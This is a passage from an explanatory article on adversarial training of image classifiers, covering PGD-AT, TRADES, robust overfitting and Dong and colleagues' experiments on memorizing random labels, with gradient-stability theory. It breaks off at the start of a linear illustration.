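# Memorization of random labels and robust overfitting in adversarial training

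## What are adversarial training, memorization and robust overfitting?

Adversarial training trains a classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Researchers study it mostly on neural networks that classify images, where a change too slight for a person to notice can cause the network to misclassify an image. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image.

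Beyond a certain point, more adversarial training makes a network less robust on new images, even though it keeps getting more robust on the images it trains on. This is called robust overfitting, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists it as a central failure mode of adversarial training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2021) argued that the cause is memorization. A network memorizes a training label when it fits the label even though patterns shared with other examples don't predict it.

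### Adversarial examples and PGD-AT

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a small allowed distance so that the classifier gets it wrong. Write $x$ for a natural (unchanged) image, $y$ for its label, and $f_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the classes. The allowed versions of the image form the set

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

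The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most experiments use $p = \infty$, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value; some use $p = 2$, which limits the Euclidean size of the whole change. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. With $p = \infty$, the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so all 3,072 colour values in an image may change at once, each by at most 8 levels on its scale from 0 to 255.

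Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy measured with it overstates the network's robustness.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the training problem as a minimum over a maximum. For $n$ training examples it reads

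$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. The label is one-hot, meaning it puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on all others. The inner maximization searches for the allowed version of each image with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss.

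Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), approximates it. PGD starts at a random point in $\mathcal{S}(x)$ and repeats the step

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\big(x' + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, commonly with $\alpha = 2/255$. Ten steps of 2 levels are enough to cross the allowed range of 16 levels from any starting point.

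Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes near the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close, though it cannot rule out a rare point with a much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. For the outer problem, they held each adversarial example fixed and updated the network's weights with an ordinary gradient step. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions at exact maxima. Deep networks meet neither condition, but the training loss still fell steadily.

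This procedure, called PGD-AT, minimizes the classification loss only on PGD adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their wide network reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% natural accuracy. They also found that robustness requires more network capacity, because the decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each image instead of a single point. Small networks trained with PGD-AT sometimes predicted the same class for every input.

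### TRADES and its separate loss on natural images

The main alternative to PGD-AT comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They started from an identity. Robust error equals natural error plus boundary error, where boundary error counts the images that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

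$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \cdot \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i) \,\|\, f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}.$$

The natural loss $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$ is cross-entropy on the unchanged image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Here it penalizes changes in the prediction under attack. The inner search again uses PGD, this time to increase the divergence. PGD must start from a tiny random perturbation of $x$, because the divergence is at its minimum at $x$ and its gradient there is zero.

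The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.64% to 84.92% and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 49.14% to 56.61%. Most later work uses $\beta = 6$.

TRADES uses the label differently from PGD-AT, which matters a great deal when labels are wrong. PGD-AT trains only on adversarial images, and the label determines both the loss and the direction of the attack. TRADES uses the label only in the loss on natural images, not in its penalty.

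Suppose a two-class network gives a picture probability 0.9 of being a cat, and 0.3 after an attack. With the label "cat", the PGD-AT loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. The TRADES loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ for the natural image plus a penalty of $6 \times 0.79 \approx 4.77$. Changing the label to "dog" leaves the TRADES attack and penalty the same and raises only the natural loss, to $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Under PGD-AT the attack has to reverse direction, because the most damaging change for the label "dog" makes the picture look more like a cat.

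### How ordinary networks fit random labels

With real labels, it is hard to tell memorization from learning, since a network may classify a training image correctly for either reason. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang (not the Hongyang Zhang of TRADES), Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and trained standard networks without adversarial training. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorizing.

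A small version of the Inception architecture, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels and no regularization (methods that restrain overfitting), it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. The researchers did not retune anything between the two runs, and the random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The networks also fitted the labels when the researchers replaced the images with pure noise.

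This was awkward for the standard accounts of generalization, the ability to do about as well on new data as in training. In those accounts a network generalizes because the functions it can represent are limited in some way. One classical measure of that limit is the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of functions $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}\Big],$$

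where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the tosses. It is close to a formal version of the experiment, since it measures how well the best function in the class can match random labels. If a network can match nearly all of them, the complexity is near 1, its highest value, and the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error permits any gap at all. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws out the contrapositive: had the effective class been simple, random labels would have shown up as high training error, and they did not.

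Uniform stability measures how much the trained network depends on any one example. It is a property of the training algorithm and takes no account of the labels, so it cannot explain why the same algorithm and architecture produced a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones. Regularization does not explain generalization either, because networks generalized fairly well without it and mostly still fitted random labels with it.

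A network can be large enough to represent a solution that its training procedure does not find. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which is about 103,000 weights for the CIFAR-10 training set. Yet AlexNet, an older architecture with well over a million weights, failed to converge on random labels when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

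### The discovery and size of robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on the test set, and practitioners had come to train for as long as they could. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this habit is harmful in adversarial training. They ran PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error under PGD-10 fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training set kept falling.

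The best checkpoint is the saved copy of the network with the lowest robust test error at any point in training. The final figure is the average over the last five epochs. The difference, the best-to-final gap, is the usual measure of robust overfitting. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score flatters it slightly, though Rice and colleagues recovered almost the same figure by early stopping on held-out training images. They found the gap on every dataset they tried:

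| Dataset and method | Budget (largest change per value) | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 44.1% | 50.6% | 6.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers), PGD-AT | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), PGD-AT | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, PGD-AT | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

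The TRADES and ImageNet rows need care. For TRADES, the researchers' own, slightly stronger PGD attack put the best checkpoint at 45.0%, which narrows the gap to 5.6 points. For ImageNet, they kept training publicly released models instead of training from scratch, and the final error varied by almost 9 points from epoch to epoch. The ImageNet network also got worse on clean images, with natural error rising from 37.0% to 50.5%.

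On CIFAR-10, natural test error, which is measured on unchanged images, fell slightly from 13.9% to 13.4% while PGD-AT lost 8.2 points of robustness. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove robust overfitting, and on SVHN it appeared even before the first learning-rate cut. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at larger budgets and relatively faint at 2/255.

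In ordinary training, by contrast, test loss tends to improve gradually, so the best checkpoint is normally close to the last one. In the random-label study, Zhang's team saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10 with true labels. But in the same study, an ImageNet network trained without data augmentation (random crops and similar variations of the images) peaked at 72.57% test accuracy and finished at 67.18%.

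Robust overfitting is narrower than poor robust generalization, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes the two. The robust generalization gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy. It can be wide without robust overfitting if robust test accuracy only levels off while robust training accuracy climbs. Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure that occurs only in single-step adversarial training. Robustness against multi-step attacks drops abruptly from its peak to nearly 0%, as *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

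### Why PGD figures need a second test

All these error rates come from PGD, which can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point. Also, when a network gives its chosen class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes, so PGD has no direction to follow. An overconfident defence can therefore score well without being robust.

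Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when all the network's class scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as a failure for the network if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

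Croce and Hein tested 49 published models this way and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The drops were smaller for the methods that matter here. A PGD-AT model from Rice's team fell from a reported 58% to 53.42% and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%, which cut PGD-AT's lead from about 1.5 points to about 0.3. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack, so its figures are also upper bounds on true robustness. If a remedy for robust overfitting gains a point or two but was tested only with PGD-10, it may only have made PGD-10 less effective.

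## Can an adversarially trained network memorize random labels?

An adversarially trained network can memorize random labels, but only with some training methods. Dong and colleagues found that a network trained with TRADES fits random labels almost perfectly, even under attack, while the same network trained with PGD-AT fails to fit them.

Most of the team worked in Tsinghua University's computer science department. The first author, Yinpeng Dong, and the corresponding author, Jun Zhu, worked both there and at the company RealAI. Ke Xu was visiting from Carnegie Mellon University. The team presented the work in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

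Other researchers had already trained networks to nearly 100% robust accuracy on their training images, but always with the true labels. Random labels make the task much harder. To fit an image under attack, a network has to give the assigned label everywhere in the box of allowed changes around that image. If the boxes of two images overlap, the network can't fit both unless they have the same label. At a budget of 8/255, the boxes don't overlap only if the two images differ by more than 16 levels in at least one of their 3,072 colour values.

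With true labels, the decision boundary only has to separate images of different classes. When labels are random, any two images have a nine in ten chance of getting different labels, even if both show cats. The boundary then has to pass between images that look alike while keeping its distance from both.

### The main experiment

Dong and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a large 28-layer residual network, on two copies of CIFAR-10, one with its true labels and one with every label replaced by a class drawn uniformly at random from all ten. The training attack was PGD-10 with a maximum perturbation of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, and the TRADES weight β was 6. They used no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

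Because TRADES and PGD-AT use different attacks in training, the team measured robust accuracy for both with PGD-10 on the cross-entropy loss.

With true labels, PGD-AT and TRADES both reached almost 100% natural and robust training accuracy. With random labels, TRADES reached 99.80% accuracy on natural training images and 99.55% under attack, while PGD-AT failed to converge. This difference was unexpected because the two methods behave similarly on true labels.

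Lack of capacity can't explain PGD-AT's failure. Both methods trained the same architecture, and training with TRADES produced weights that give the assigned random label for 99.55% of the training images under a cross-entropy attack. Those weights come close to solving PGD-AT's training problem, but training with PGD-AT doesn't reach them. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients.

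The 99.55% was measured with PGD-10, so it is an upper bound on robust training accuracy. A stronger attack might find points in some training images' boxes where the network does not predict the assigned label. But it would have to succeed on a very large share of the images to change the conclusion, because a network that had memorized nothing would match only about a tenth of the random labels.

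### Other datasets, networks and budgets

The team then varied the experiment one factor at a time. The result was the same on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, PGD-AT failed again, and TRADES converged but did not reach 100% training accuracy.

Two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and deep layer aggregation (DLA), showed the same contrast. TRADES may need more epochs with DenseNet-121, which is the smaller network. In the other results too, a network that has not fitted its labels by the end of a run may just need more epochs.

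The contrast also held under the $\ell_2$ threat model, which instead limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, here to 1.0. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could move a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or make much smaller changes across the image.

The size of the budget matters more. At 16/255, twice the usual budget, TRADES still fitted the random labels. At 32/255 neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy, but neither did adversarial training with true labels, so the random labels can't be the whole reason. Dong and colleagues again point to unstable gradients. Overlapping boxes may also contribute, since the boxes around two images with different labels now overlap unless the images differ by more than 64 levels in at least one pixel value.

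At the other end of the range, PGD-AT did fit random labels when the perturbation budget was only 1/255. Dong and colleagues list the budget in their conference slides among the settings that don't change the finding, but their own results support this only for a middle range of budgets, which includes the usual 8/255. Within that range, the failure of PGD-AT seems hard to fix, since larger networks, a weaker training attack and other optimizers did not make it converge.

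### Partly random labels

In real datasets, only some labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore also varied the noise rate, the share of training labels replaced with random classes, from 0% to 100%. They used weight decay and data augmentation for the learning curves in this experiment, so the conditions differ from those of the main experiment.

The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate until the network failed to converge. Memorization would be expected to produce this pattern, because fitting wrong labels keeps training accuracy high but doesn't help the network classify new images. For TRADES with weight decay and augmentation, the natural gap rose from 15.24 points with true labels to 89.58 with completely random ones, while the robust gap rose from 48.12 to 69.38.

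PGD-AT failed to converge at a noise rate of 80%, even though the labels still contain a clear pattern. The replacement labels come from all ten classes, so a tenth of them are correct by chance, and about 28% of all labels are correct. Among the cat images, for example, "cat" is still by far the most common label, because each wrong class accounts for only about 8% of the labels.

When training did converge, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy training labels. The network first learned patterns that many images share and only later memorized the labels that contradicted those patterns. Researchers had seen the same order in ordinary training.

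Robust test accuracy also peaked and then fell at a noise rate of 0%, which is ordinary robust overfitting. The similar curves are one reason to suspect that memorization causes it, but they don't prove it, because the 0% run has no random labels to memorize.

### Do regularizers prevent memorization?

Standard recipes for adversarial training include regularizers, so the unregularized result might have little relevance to practice. Dong and colleagues trained networks with TRADES using several combinations of three regularizers: data augmentation by random crops and flips, weight decay of 0.0002, and dropout at a rate of 0.2. All figures in the table are percentages, and the robust ones come from PGD-10.

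| Regularizers | True labels: natural training accuracy | True labels: robust training accuracy | True labels: robust test accuracy | Random labels: natural training accuracy | Random labels: robust training accuracy | Random labels: robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73 | 99.65 | 37.47 | 99.80 | 99.55 | 0.15 |
| Augmentation | 99.57 | 97.03 | 45.37 | 99.36 | 86.10 | 0.24 |
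| Weight decay | 99.59 | 99.53 | 38.94 | 99.84 | 99.53 | 0.23 |
| Dropout | 99.65 | 99.40 | 39.86 | 99.15 | 92.23 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 99.50 | 97.28 | 49.16 | 99.25 | 69.62 | 0.24 |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.41 | 99.20 | 41.64 | 99.38 | 81.57 | 0.19 |

They conclude that regularizers "do not significantly affect" the network's ability to memorize adversarial examples with random labels. The table supports this conclusion for natural images, on which training accuracy with random labels stayed above 99% in every row.

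The conclusion is too strong for adversarial examples. Augmentation and weight decay together cut robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 69.62%. With true labels, they lower it by only 2.4 points, so they interfere with memorization far more than with fitting in general.

Weight decay has almost no effect by itself (0.02 points), but it more than doubles the drop when added to augmentation (from 13.5 points to 29.9) or dropout (from 7.3 points to 18.0). The table has one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, though a drop of about 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

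Augmentation probably matters because it multiplies what the network has to memorize. With the usual four-pixel margin, random crops and flips turn each image into 162 versions. With true labels this is easy, since a shifted or mirrored cat still looks like a cat. With random labels, the network has to assign an arbitrary class to every version and maintain that prediction throughout the box around it. The table suggests that the network can fit the versions themselves, because natural accuracy hardly changes, but can't maintain its predictions throughout the boxes.

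A weaker form of the researchers' conclusion does hold, which is that regularizers reduce memorization without preventing it. Even at 69.62%, the network predicts the random label under attack for nearly 35,000 images. The DenseNet-121 result suggests that longer training might also close some of the difference.

This matters for the argument about robust overfitting because Dong and colleagues ran most of their experiments on that problem with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and a weight decay of 0.0005, two and a half times as strong as in the table. The near-perfect memorization of random labels comes from a setting that favours memorization much more.

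Regularizers also made a difference when the team started TRADES training on true labels from weights that had already fitted random labels. Without regularizers, this network had worse test accuracy than one that started from ordinary random weights. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum (which carries part of each weight update into the next), the two reached nearly the same test accuracy.

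### Why robust test accuracy falls below chance

Robust test accuracy after training on random labels is about 0.2% in every row of the table, far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This can look like a mistake, or like the network has learned to give wrong answers.

Natural test accuracy is between 9.04% and 10.13%, as expected, because the network's answers are unrelated to the true classes and so match them about one time in ten. A correct answer counts towards robust accuracy only if the attack fails to change it, and the attack succeeds if it finds a single point in the box where the network gives a different class.

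Without regularizers, the network trained on random labels got 979 of the 10,000 test images right by luck, and about 15 of those (1.5%) were still classified correctly under PGD-10. After training on true labels, the figure was 48% under the same attack. The random-label network's answers on new images are therefore extremely easy to change.

The reason is probably the shape of the decision boundary. To fit random labels, the network builds a separate region around each training image, often with different classes next to one another. A test image falls between these regions, where a small change is enough to move it into another class. TRADES penalizes unstable predictions on the training images, but the resulting stability does not carry over to new images.

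The lowest possible robust accuracy is zero, and a classifier can reach 10% under attack only if its predictions are stable. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" gets 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, and no attack can lower that score because its answer never changes.

### Later tests

No one seems to have independently repeated the full random-label experiment, although Dong and colleagues published their code. The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* relies on their results to describe how PGD-AT and TRADES handle random labels. A later study randomized only some of the labels.

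*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gave random labels to only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and trained networks with both PGD-AT and TRADES. The final robustness did not change. Because robustness was measured on test images, this result doesn't show whether the networks memorized the random labels. It suggests that the hardest tenth of the training images do little more harm with random labels than with their original ones.

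It would also be wrong to infer from the main experiment that PGD-AT memorizes less than other methods on real data. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) measures memorization image by image, with a score that compares networks trained with and without a given image:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid x_i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid x_i \text{ left out}].$$

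If networks classify an image correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 25% of the time when it isn't, its score is 0.70. The networks usually need to train on that image to classify it correctly, so they have memorized it in the sense used here.

The researchers computed the score for 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images with their real labels. Although PGD-AT can't fit CIFAR-100 when all its labels are random, its scores on these images were generally higher than those of ordinary training, and it memorized many images that ordinary training did not. The researchers consider this a major reason why adversarially trained networks reveal more about which images were in their training data.

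## Why does PGD-AT fail on random labels when TRADES succeeds?

PGD-AT fails on random labels because minimizing the loss on adversarial examples early in training doesn't move the model towards weights that solve its training problem, even though such weights exist. TRADES succeeds because it first fits the unchanged images and only later makes those predictions robust to attack.

The experiments support this well, but it is less certain what goes wrong at the start. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that change too abruptly from one step to the next. A tendency to give every image the same prediction would also explain most of these results.

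### Ruling out the training settings

Dong and colleagues first changed the settings of PGD-AT one at a time on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and it failed to converge every time. They replaced WRN-28-10 with two larger networks of the same family, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 (the numbers give depth and width). They weakened the attack to the single-step fast gradient sign method, with and without a random starting point and a step of 10/255. For the optimizer, they tried Adam and stochastic gradient descent with either ordinary or Nesterov momentum. They used learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, with both stepwise and cosine schedules.

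A crude single-step attack is enough to cause the failure, so the failure doesn't depend on finding a point close to the worst one in the box.

Only changing the perturbation budget made a difference. PGD-AT can fit random labels at 1/255 but fails at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. A threshold had to exist because PGD-AT with a budget of zero is ordinary training, which can fit random labels.

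The team concluded that the loss function was the likely cause. But they varied only one factor at a time, so PGD-AT might still fit random labels under some combination of changes, such as a larger network with a lower learning rate.

### How the two methods start

During about the first 25 epochs of TRADES training on random labels, natural training accuracy starts to rise while robust training accuracy doesn't. The network memorizes the unchanged images before the adversarial ones.

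To see why, Dong and colleagues measured the gradient norm of each part of the loss, which is the length of its gradient with respect to the weights. A part with a larger norm has more influence on the next update. In the first epochs, the KL penalty had a much smaller norm than the natural loss, so the natural loss dominated the updates. Later the penalty had the larger norm, and the network began to fit the adversarial examples. The penalty's gradient is probably small at first because an untrained network gives similar probabilities to most images, so an attack can't change its predictions much and there is little to penalize.

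PGD-AT has only one loss, but the team rewrote it as two parts to compare it with TRADES:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \mathcal{R}(x, y, \theta).$$

The remainder $\mathcal{R}$ is the extra loss that the attack causes. For the cat picture used earlier, the PGD-AT loss of 1.20 is a natural loss of 0.11 plus a remainder of 1.10 (both parts are rounded). The PGD-AT and TRADES losses therefore include the same natural loss and differ in what they add to it.

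The team divided the gradient norm of the added part by that of the natural loss over the first 1,000 weight updates. The ratio was consistently higher for PGD-AT than for TRADES, so the attack influences the earliest updates more in PGD-AT.

The remainder's gradient might point in much the same direction as the natural one, so a ratio of lengths isn't enough to tell whether that influence is harmful. The team next examined how steady the gradients are.

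### Theorem 1

Write $\mathcal{J}(x, y, \theta)$ for the PGD-AT loss on one example, meaning the highest cross-entropy loss anywhere in $\mathcal{S}(x)$. Suppose that changing the input changes the weight gradient of the cross-entropy loss at a limited rate $K$:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\|_2 \le K \|x' - x\|_p$$

for every $x$, every $x'$ in $\mathcal{S}(x)$ and every $\theta$. Theorem 1 of Dong and colleagues then states that for any two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

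$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(x, y, \theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(x, y, \theta_2)\|_2 \le \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_1}(x), y) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_2}(x), y)\|_2 + 2\epsilon K.$$

At $\theta_1$, the gradient of $\mathcal{J}$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ at the worst point in the box. That point is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the gradient of $\mathcal{J}$ differs from the natural gradient by at most $\epsilon K$. The same holds at $\theta_2$. We can therefore get from the adversarial gradient at $\theta_1$ to the one at $\theta_2$ in three steps: to the natural gradient at $\theta_1$, then to the natural gradient at $\theta_2$, then to the adversarial gradient at $\theta_2$. The first and last steps each change the gradient by at most $\epsilon K$, and the triangle inequality then proves the result.

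As $\theta_1$ approaches $\theta_2$, the first term on the right approaches zero, but $2\epsilon K$ does not change. The theorem therefore allows the gradient to jump after an arbitrarily small update.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, had already proved a similar bound. They made the extra assumption that the natural gradient changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|$ when the weights change, and they obtained

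$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\epsilon K$$

as the limit on the change in the adversarial gradient (they write $L_{\theta x}$ for $K$). Putting their assumption into Theorem 1 gives their result, so Theorem 1 is slightly more general.

Liu and colleagues also explain that the jump occurs because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst point from one side of the box to the other. They sketch a case with a single weight $\theta$, an input $x = 1$ and the loss $\ln(1 + e^{\theta x})$. The worst input is $1 + \epsilon$ when $\theta$ is slightly positive and $1 - \epsilon$ when it is slightly negative. Near $\theta = 0$ the gradient is half the input, so it jumps from $(1 - \epsilon)/2$ to $(1 + \epsilon)/2$ as $\theta$ crosses zero. The rate $K$ is 1/2 at $\theta = 0$, so this jump of $\epsilon$ is exactly $2\epsilon K$.

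Both bounds assume functions smoother than most image classifiers. The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its gradient jumps at zero even without an attack. Liu and colleagues account for these jumps by adding constants to their assumptions, and the $2\epsilon$ term remains.

### What the gradient measurements add

Dong and colleagues measured how much the gradient actually changes, because an upper bound only limits how much it can change. They took an untrained network, moved its weights a small distance in a random direction, generated new adversarial examples and compared the gradients before and after. The PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly even for small moves, while the gradients of TRADES and of the natural loss changed more smoothly.

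They also measured the cosine similarity between gradients for the same data from one epoch to the next. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was lower under PGD-AT than under TRADES.

The jumps may depend on the stage of training. When Liu and colleagues moved the weights of trained CIFAR-10 networks in random directions, the adversarial examples stayed mostly the same. The examples changed a great deal only when the weights moved along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply.

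Abrupt gradients can't be the whole explanation for PGD-AT's failure on random labels. Theorem 1 holds for any labels, yet PGD-AT reaches almost 100% training accuracy when they are true. The measurement on an untrained network should also come out about the same for true and random labels, because the network hasn't yet learned anything about either. Something about random labels must make abrupt gradients harder to overcome.

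Dong and colleagues offer a possible reason for the case of partly random labels. They replaced 80% of the training labels at random, then compared gradient norms on 100 training images with wrong labels and 100 with correct ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which gave the network a pattern to learn. In PGD-AT, the two groups had almost equal gradients. Since wrong labels greatly outnumber correct ones here, the team argues that the unstable gradients from wrongly labelled images overwhelm the useful ones.

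Completely random labels have no shared pattern, so similar images push the weights in conflicting directions. With true labels, many cat images push the weights in similar directions, and these updates add up even if each is noisy.

### Is TRADES really more stable?

The theory doesn't prove that TRADES has steadier gradients. The assumption behind Theorem 1 concerns cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the labelled class, while the KL penalty depends on the probabilities of all the classes. Dong and colleagues therefore had to assume separately that the gradient of the divergence has a norm of at most $K'\|x' - x\|_p$. Their bound for TRADES has the extra term $2\beta\epsilon K'$ in place of $2\epsilon K$.

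They acknowledge that the two bounds can't be compared, because no known relation connects $K'$ to $K$. If the constants were equal, the extra term for TRADES would be six times as large at the usual $\beta = 6$. The case for TRADES rests on the measurements, especially the finding that the natural loss dominates early.

The KL penalty in TRADES can itself cause instability later in training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with true labels, mostly on CIFAR-100, in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. In one unstable run, the gradient norm of the penalty spiked at epoch 102, while that of the natural loss stayed fairly steady. The direction of the full gradient changed sharply at the same updates.

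How often this instability occurs depends on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, Li and colleagues found it in 7 of 10 runs at $\beta = 3$ and in none at $\beta = 6$. With batches of 128, it appeared in 1 of 10 runs at $\beta = 6$. The random-label experiments used $\beta = 6$, so instability was probably uncommon in them.

Instability can also distort the measurement of robustness. One unstable network had 28.72% robust accuracy under PGD-10 and 10.42% under AutoAttack, while a normal run with the same settings had 24.41% and 20.27%. This gap is another reason to check the random-label result for TRADES with AutoAttack.

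### Starting with the natural loss

The most convincing test changes only the start of training. Dong and colleagues added the natural loss to PGD-AT and trained on random labels with

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ (1 - \gamma)\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \gamma \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) \Big\}.$$

This is ordinary training at $\gamma = 0$ and PGD-AT at $\gamma = 1$. When the team raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1, training converged.

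By the end, the network was training on the same loss that had failed when used from the start. Gradient steps can therefore reach a solution to this loss once the network has fitted the natural images, so the obstacle lies early in training.

It also shows that the KL penalty isn't essential. The mixed loss has no such penalty, and its attack uses the random label, as in PGD-AT. But like TRADES, it has a period in which the natural loss dominates.

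Liu and colleagues got a similar result by starting with a small budget. They trained LeNet, a small network, on MNIST handwritten digits with their true labels, using a final budget of 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The narrowest versions of the network failed to converge when the budget was constant but trained well when it rose gradually from zero. Starting with a small learning rate instead was less reliable, and training sometimes failed at two of the three final learning rates they tested.

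These experiments show where the problem lies, but not what causes it. A gentler start could help by making the gradients steadier, as Dong and colleagues argue. It could also help by removing a pull that would otherwise keep the network near its starting point.

### A linear illustration

A linear classifier illustrates how such a pull can arise. This example isn't part of Dong and colleagues' account. It uses a formula for the adversarial loss that Liu and colleagues derive for logistic regression.

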